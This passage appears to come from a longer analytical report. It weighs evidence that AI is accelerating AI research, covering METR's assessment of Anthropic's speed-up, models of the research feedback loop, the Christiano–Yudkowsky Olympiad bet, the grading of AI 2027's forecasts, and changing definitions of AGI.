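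Better data could narrow the disagreement considerably. According to Cunningham and colleagues, there are almost no public figures on how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers, and estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024 are uncertain. The companies have both sets of figures, but until they publish them, the change in the gain per index point is probably more informative than its level, because errors that affect every year equally distort the change less. Sceptics should become less confident if the gain climbs from about 9% towards 15% over several generations of models, and believers in a software explosion should become less confident if it stays flat while AI takes over more of the work.

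## The measured research speed-up at Anthropic in 2026

The 2026 estimates of the feedback loop relied heavily on people's reports of how productive AI had made them. METR had already found that such reports can be badly wrong. In its randomised trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They believed AI had made them faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026).

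METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, considered these results unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and AI probably helped these developers the most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not accurately time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but could not say by how much.

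The early evidence from Anthropic was also weak. In its February 2026 risk report, the company used a staff survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents must still have more than doubled researchers' total output. That is a big assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

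### Eleven weeks of access

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far, because it relies on the company's internal records. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try Anthropic's unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

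The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
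| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval makes the result look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and a value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

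METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the opposite concern, that Anthropic might tune its models more heavily to the benchmarks it uses internally. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison.

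The rise could also have been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Claude Mythos, introduced in 2026, appears to belong to a larger class of models than Anthropic's earlier ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledged that a jump at Mythos with no other change could explain the results from the public models alone. The unreleased models METR included make this less plausible, because their scores kept rising quickly. But when dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted quite well. Some lasting acceleration seems likely, but it may be well below 1.9.

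METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and this guess is right, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI multiplies its pace by about 1.7.

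Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's finding covered only tasks that people can specify clearly and grade.

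### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic had said in advance what degree of acceleration would concern it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, describes the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognises "dramatically accelerated progress" if two conditions hold. Its models' overall capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

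In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

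Cotra thinks the November assessment shows that Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" it. Both positions are defensible, because the policy sets a number without specifying how to measure it, and no available method could distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR compared the recent pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. METR's index also covers well-specified tasks rather than overall capabilities.

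### What the redactions conceal

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

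Outsiders can examine the published index scores and argue about how to fit trend lines to them. But they don't have METR's evidence for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, or for concluding that no significant bottleneck was visible over the next twelve months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thought the second conclusion was important.

There are some reasons to trust this testimony. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming its own forecast. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and it admitted that criticising redactions could affect that access. Midway through the work, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing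 power between capabilities and safety.

Popper held that an effect can refute a theory only if other people can reproduce it, and nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce this one. It seems reasonable for outsiders to shift their views in the same direction as METR, but by less. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

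### Cotra's inference to tenfold labour

Cotra argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers' labour about ten times faster.

The first step is to separate software's contribution from that of computing power. Suppose better software and more training compute each contributed half of the old pace. If compute's contribution stays the same, software's must triple for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software had contributed two thirds of the old pace, its contribution would have to be 2.5 times as large. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

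The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experimental computing power matter equally and can partly replace each other, as in the production function with ρ at zero. Research input then rises with the square root of labour, so software progress that is two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. This result depends heavily on the assumed weights, since it would be about 3 to 5 times as much labour if labour had a weight of two thirds, and 8 to 27 times as much if it had a weight of one third.

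In the third step, Cotra pointed out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour must keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. She thought that after several months this might require about ten times the original amount of labour.

We can check the third step with the model used to estimate r. Suppose that software efficiency previously tripled every year, that each doubling of efficiency makes further progress twice as hard (β = 1), and that extra research input is fully effective (λ = 1). Suppose also that experimental computing power stays on its old trend.

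| Pace of software progress | Labour needed at first | Labour needed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 4 times | 12 times |
| 2.5 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 81 times |

In the first row, software ends the six months 1.7 times as efficient as on the old trend, so research input has to be 1.7 times higher again, and labour three times higher. Cotra's tenfold estimate fits this row but is far below the other two. If ideas get harder to find only half as quickly (β = 0.5), the first and last rows end at about 7 and 27.

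An 81-fold increase is hard to believe because METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. So if the model is roughly right, software progress was probably closer to twice its old pace than three times, or AI caused less of the speed-up. The estimate also shrinks quickly if the acceleration was smaller. With METR's figure of 1.4 and equal contributions from software and compute, the first two steps give software progress at 1.8 times its old pace and only about three times as much labour.

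Cotra noted that her estimate agreed well with reports from Anthropic's staff, who said AI made them about twelve times faster. But this figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its own trial is a good reason to do so. Cotra also had in mind researchers doing everything ten times faster, including thinking and talking to each other, which is different from being faster at one's own tasks. Her argument does support the weaker claim that labour must have sped up by more than overall progress did, provided that AI caused most of the acceleration.

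### Davidson's three links

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, who worked on Forethought's estimates of r, considered what METR's finding implies for an intelligence explosion. He divided the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. An explosion on fixed hardware requires the three links together to be strong enough.

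He thought the first link was much stronger than he had previously believed. Research labour seemed to have increased greatly, while index scores rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

He changed his mind only slightly about the second link, because computing power could still hold research back. METR's finding counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, on which extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. In the production function with ρ at −1 and equal shares, unlimited labour can only double research input. If labour alone made software progress 2.5 times as fast, this version is wrong. With ρ at −0.25, research input can rise at most sixteenfold, and tripling it takes about fourteen times as much labour. METR's finding is compatible with this milder bottleneck. Davidson finds such moderate views more plausible than the extreme one. He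 also suggested that some algorithms might work only in larger models, in which case companies could not find them without more training compute.

The third link matters more to people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If progress sped up without much more research effort, each unit of effort must have produced more than before. Davidson concluded that anyone who accepts the acceleration has to raise their estimate of the strength of at least one link, unless hiring or experimental computing power also grew much faster.

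This exception matters because METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is different from the computing power available for experiments, and at least one researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was the main cause. Davidson himself said the evidence was far from overwhelming and the question "could still go either way".

### What people had said beforehand

Weeks earlier, on 27 September, the well-known sceptic Naam had written that the loop would have to be several times stronger to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, says one of Naam's main arguments was that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's finding is evidence against that argument, though Naam's view was reasonable given the public models. The finding hardly affects his estimate of the loop's strength, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can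 still speed up research.

In November, after METR's assessment, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data mostly from OpenAI and Google to check benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Compared with results on the companies' real work, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam had already argued in September that real research is harder than benchmarks, so he was not inventing an excuse. But these figures do not rebut METR, because they measure the length of task an AI can complete alone rather than the pace at which a company improves its models.

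Also in September, Narayanan argued that automating tasks differs from speeding up progress, and that faster progress differs from recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. He predicted that even complete automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden break. If METR is right about AI's role, partial automation has already sped up progress on the index, so automation and progress are more closely linked than he suggested. His prediction about complete automation remains untested.

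Many people who take an intelligence explosion seriously did not expect the finding either. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff felt four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely, defining it as AI being as useful to Anthropic as having its technical employees work four hours for every one. He said he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed it, so he had stated in advance what would change his mind. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

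METR's finding did not surprise Mowshowitz, who pointed out that documents accompanying two recent Anthropic models had already given speed-up estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. People who expected a smaller speed-up cannot now count the doubling as a successful prediction of their theory. The doubling may still favour their theory if rival theories made it even less likely, but few people wrote down the probabilities needed to check.

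METR's finding that AI was still mostly helping people cannot do much to settle the disagreement over explosive growth, because most sceptics and believers had already agreed about this stage. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly expected AI to progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer, and their predictions diverged only after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at AI companies were.

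### Why one speed-up need not compound

If a company that used to make one year's progress per year now makes two, it could continue at that pace indefinitely, or it could make four years' progress the next year and eight the year after. Only the second case is an intelligence explosion, but both look the same so far. Cotra states this condition in the subtitle: a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year *if* acceleration compounds.

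Telling them apart would require seeing a second increase in pace, caused by the AI systems that the first increase produced. A single comparison of the periods before and after October 2025 cannot show this. Checking whether Anthropic's scores rose faster in late 2026 than in the months just after October 2025 would be more informative, but there are too few models to split well into two groups.

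The pace might level off as ideas get harder to find. In the first row of the table above, labour has to triple in six months just to keep software progress at twice its old pace. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had become more expensive.

The index can be used to check whether the feedback loop has become strong enough to sustain itself. Dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. If AI multiplied research labour by ten over those 29 points, the gain was about 8% per point. This is close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues' figures implied for earlier models, and well below the 15% they thought necessary for self-sustaining acceleration. It is slightly above the 7% that would be enough if software efficiency were rising tenfold a year. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic's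 index may not match Epoch's exactly. Even so, one can accept Cotra's tenfold figure without concluding that an explosion will follow.

The pace could also level off if, as Ord expects, rounds of improvement eventually reach a minimum length. METR obtained the dates when Anthropic's staff first got access to each model, including models it never released. A longer series of these dates would show whether the rounds are still getting shorter.

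### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Two weeks after the assessment, METR updated its tests of public models. In the title of the post, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

Improvement is hard to measure partly because the best models now pass most of the existing tests. When a model already solves nearly every task, a better one can score only slightly higher, and the estimated improvement depends heavily on how difficult the few remaining tasks are. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its own August assessment for this reason. METR has responded by adding much longer tasks. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to complete it, but it has to estimate this time for the longest tasks.

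Another difficulty is that the easiest work to measure may not be what limits research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI has continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but remains weaker at those that require judgement. Companies can train AI by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This is harder for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

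METR therefore asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its own work, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An index of well-specified tasks could keep rising quickly while this kind of judgement barely improved. AI would then be much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones to run, and human judgement would still limit the pace of research.

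## Two sets of dated predictions: the Mathematical Olympiad bet and AI 2027

Few people had made numerical predictions that could be compared with METR's result. Christiano and Yudkowsky did so in 2021, when each gave a probability that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. In April 2025 a group of forecasters went much further and published *AI 2027*, a story with specific dates in which AI research speeds up until it produces superintelligence.

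### Looking for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what the world will look like before superintelligence exists, so they should have had plenty to bet on. They tried to find bets in November 2021 and agreed on one. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms, and the discussion below the post shows why bets were so hard to find.

Yudkowsky had named several events he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own. They included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and world output doubling in some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and he did not expect anyone to spend that much on a model before people had faced the main risks from AI. He did expect the doubling, which is his criterion for a slow takeoff. But it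 is awkward to bet on, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Christiano suggested paying out early if, for example, output grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted such conditions were somewhat arbitrary.

The two men also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk a surprising prediction. They found no clear disagreement that would be settled soon enough. Yudkowsky thought the path to superintelligence was much harder to predict than the end point. This position is coherent, but someone who holds it loses little credibility when the intervening years go unexpectedly, and so shouldn't gain much when they go as expected.

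### The terms and the result

An AI counted only if it existed before the contest and won gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually the last of the six. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, and Christiano treated this as exactly 16% after emailing him.

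Christiano's first guess was lower, at less than 4%. He explained in the comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had made it before looking at actual problems and the scores needed for medals.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported results at the gold-medal standard. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, equivalent to full marks on five problems, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Neither company's AI solved problem six. Christiano confirmed that he had lost on the gold medal, but the 2025 contest did not contradict his prediction about the hardest problem.

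The result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure as on Christiano's, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Christiano called this one bit of credit. Someone who had thought both men equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being right, up from 50%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, and that chance would have fallen to 48%.

One commenter thought that even a doubling was far too large an update, because neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, and was uneasy that his opinion was the more unusual one. Another commenter said that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%. A third gave 30%, on the intuition that the problem would prove easier than people thought. This third commenter offered no theory of takeoff, but the result favours their forecast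 over Yudkowsky's by 30 to 16, nearly as much as it favours Yudkowsky's over Christiano's.

### What an early mathematics result says about takeoff

Christiano also wrote in advance that if he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a "hard takeoff" (a sudden one) from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that takeoff depends on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on, rather than on smooth improvement as models grow. In that case, an ability might appear abruptly once somebody seriously tried to build it.

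Moving from 30% to 50%, as he committed to do, requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Since he gave gold a probability of 8% overall, he must have thought a gold medal about 13% likely if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% likely if not. By the same arithmetic, four years without a gold medal should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff to about 28%.

He also listed reasons not to make too much of the bet. It provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine, or about extrapolating trends, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. A surprise in a neglected field is compatible with Christiano's theory, which predicts smooth progress where many competitors are trying. AI had also reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, so gold a year later was early but not a sudden jump. The bet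 therefore tested the pace of AI progress in mathematics much more directly than it tested a sudden takeoff.

Later progress in mathematics is more relevant to takeoff than the bet. In September 2026, fourteen months after its AI failed problem six, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. So in at least one field, AI went very quickly from the level of a gifted teenager to solving a problem that professional mathematicians had been unable to solve. This is some evidence against the view that AI will linger near human level in every field where it reaches that level. But mathematics is unusually easy to train AI on, and companies could have achieved these gains by spending more on training, without AI systems helping with the research.

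In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano now gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. World output could not complete a four-year doubling by then, so that outcome would very probably be a fast takeoff by his own criterion.

### The dated claims in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind the scenario, summarised its dates in *Our first project*: AI agents spread by 2026, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows in late 2027.

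Some of the claims are now old enough to check. The outcomes below come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), except for the comparison of 2026 revenue figures, which comes from the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
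| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that by October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead in late 2025 | Its lead was 0 to 2 months |
| Its revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The largest company's revenue reaches a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic reached about $65 billion |
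| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Probably met, if METR is right |
| AI fully automates coding in early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence exists by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

In February 2026 the authors estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. They also reported two scores for the length of coding task that AI can complete. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 forecasting model, and at 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so the lower score is the stricter test.

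By August 2026 they had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Part of the rise may come from a change in which predictions they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the clear miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. They recorded some failures in full. Their biggest quantitative error was about how much the public would care about AI, and the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

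The claim about research speed matters most for an intelligence explosion. In February the authors graded it as behind schedule, partly because they had set the starting point too high. AI was contributing about as much to research speed in late 2025 as they had thought it was in early 2025. AI Futures Project (2026) explained to a reader that METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, came out after the scenario.

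The METR assessment in November reversed that grade. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. The 1.7 covers progress from both computing power and software, while the scenario's 1.9 covers only software. If each had contributed half of the old pace, software progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast to produce the overall figure of 1.7.

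### Later, then earlier

*AI 2027* gained a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year for the arrival of superintelligence, and that their medians were later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. It falls after the most likely year if there is a long tail of later possibilities. Critics often overlook this difference and treat the scenario as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027.

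They had said something similar at the start, which makes this less likely to be an excuse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that lead author Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also described a trade-off between detail and likelihood, since a story with many specific events is unlikely to come true as a whole.

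The predicted dates kept moving later during 2025. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because AI was managing longer coding tasks sooner than expected. In November 2026 every forecaster in the new update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

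Most of these revisions do well on the five questions about refining and protecting a theory. The forecasters made them mainly because of independent measurements, such as METR's, rather than merely because no explosion had happened. The dates moved both earlier and later, as they should if the forecasters were responding to evidence. The forecasters also made a concession about takeoff speed in August, when they began to allow for the time it takes to retrain a model with improved methods. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in their simulations.

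Kokotajlo's change to the standard for automated coding was the weakest revision. His model had required AI to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. In April he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of task doubles every four months, as he estimated, the change brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the whole shift. He may be right about the lower standard, but he needs better evidence than an impression, as would a sceptic who raised it to ten years because a model had disappointed them.

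In August, the authors said that their forecasts now assume AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that their earlier supporting documents had implied otherwise, and they edited those documents. Popper's rules permit an announced change of this kind, but a deliberate slowdown would now excuse a missed date. The authors should therefore say how large a slowdown has to be to count as an excuse, because the November forecasts exclude only a "substantial" one.

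Moving a date earlier can also count against a theory, and here it counted against the forecasting model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Scored like the Olympiad bet, that model loses to any rival that gave the result more than 4%, although the surprise was in the direction of Kokotajlo's broader view. The simpler scenario from April 2025 did better. The forecasters deserve credit for that scenario, but they also have to accept that they were wrong to move away from it.

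Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion about why. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for an AI better than the best human researchers. That forecast relies on a small fraction of the simulations from a model that had just failed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several used reports or data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought much of the revision should have come months earlier.

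### Almost everyone expected too little

*AI 2027* was unusual in predicting so much progress. Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had forecast. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

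Todd's own forecasts were mostly too low. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. When more than a thousand AI researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, their median answer was about 2054.

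How accurate forecasters appear depends on which forecasts are selected. AI Forecast Ledger, which collects the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by August 2026, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The failed predictions included AI writing 90% of code and AI being smarter than any human, both by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey whose respondents also expected too much on one well-known test, SWE-bench Verified. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual figure was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting only about half the actual amount.

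Even where forecasters were far too low, the explanation need not be acceleration. Todd gave two reasons for his errors. He had not known whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how steady progress appears in test scores. Suppose that the odds of an AI solving a problem double every month. Its score could go from 2% to 14% in the first three months, then to 57% in the next three and 91% in the three after that. The middle period looks like a surge, although the underlying rate never changed. (He did add that he had put too little weight on further acceleration.)

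Todd also pointed out that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone who cites the underestimates as evidence for a fast takeoff should mention this forecast too, even if slow adoption explains why it was right.

### Why a good record does not confirm an explosion

A forecaster who has been right about the pace of AI deserves more trust, including on questions that nobody can check yet. Kokotajlo's record goes back to 2021, when he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten later called a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. He promised a sequel covering 2027 and beyond but did not write it at the time, so this record stops before the period in which he expects an explosion.

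A made-up example shows how much such trust might matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster has good judgement about AI. The reader puts the probability of an intelligence explosion at 60% if the forecaster's judgement is good and 30% if it is not, which gives 45% overall. If the forecaster's predictions then prove right, and that was twice as likely with good judgement as without it, the chance that the forecaster has good judgement rises to 67% and the probability of an explosion rises to 50%. This increase is useful, but it comes entirely from greater trust in the forecaster.

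The *AI 2027* team's method of checking its scenario could make the evidence for a fast takeoff look stronger than it is, because it assumes that events will follow the scenario's order, including the explosion. In February the team estimated that events had moved at 65% of the scenario's pace and stretched the remaining dates to match. The scenario's takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end around the middle of 2029. A rival scenario could match *AI 2027* until the end of 2026 and then have progress stay at twice its old pace for a decade. Every claim checked so far would get the same grade in both, so the checks favor neither scenario (the likelihood ratio is 1).

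The speed-up in research counts against people who thought AI would barely help researchers by now, but not against the rival scenario, which also includes it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, made a related objection to the November update. People who expect superintelligence late mostly doubt that AI which excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else, because it may need slow-to-collect data from other fields. Faster AI research is not evidence against that doubt.

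Kokotajlo has since given a forecast that does concern this step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, such an explosion by then would favour his view by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1. An observer who began with 50% confidence in Kokotajlo's view would move to 71% if it happened and 38% if it did not.

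## What "AGI" and "superintelligence" have been taken to mean

We can compare Kokotajlo's odds with Erdil's because both concern AI more competent than any human expert. But people who argue about whether artificial general intelligence has arrived often mean different things by it. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that it had, or probably had. Whether they were right depends on the definition, and definitions have changed a good deal since 1997.

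### From Gubrud to Bostrom

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about how new technologies might start an arms race. He judged systems by how much human work they could take over, and had in mind ones that could replace human brains in tasks such as running a factory, flying a plane or planning a battle.

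Hardly anyone noticed the first use of "AGI", and other researchers came up with the term again about five years later. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that he and a co-editor needed a title for a book on AI with broad abilities. They thought "Real AI" was too controversial, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The name distinguished broad systems from narrow ones such as chess programs, but it set no standard for how capable a system had to be. Goertzel admits that "general" is a problematic word, since every real system is better at some problems than others.

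Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence sets a level of ability, that of an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. This is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. Some writers have since merged AGI with superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by the US Marine Corps University, defines AGI in almost the same words Bostrom used for superintelligence. By that definition, an AI that only equalled people at everything would not be AGI.

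### Work, learning and test scores

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires both autonomy and economic value. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither. Fortune (2025) loosened the charter's wording by describing AGI as performing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. This description leaves out physical work and allows AGI to match human performance without exceeding it.

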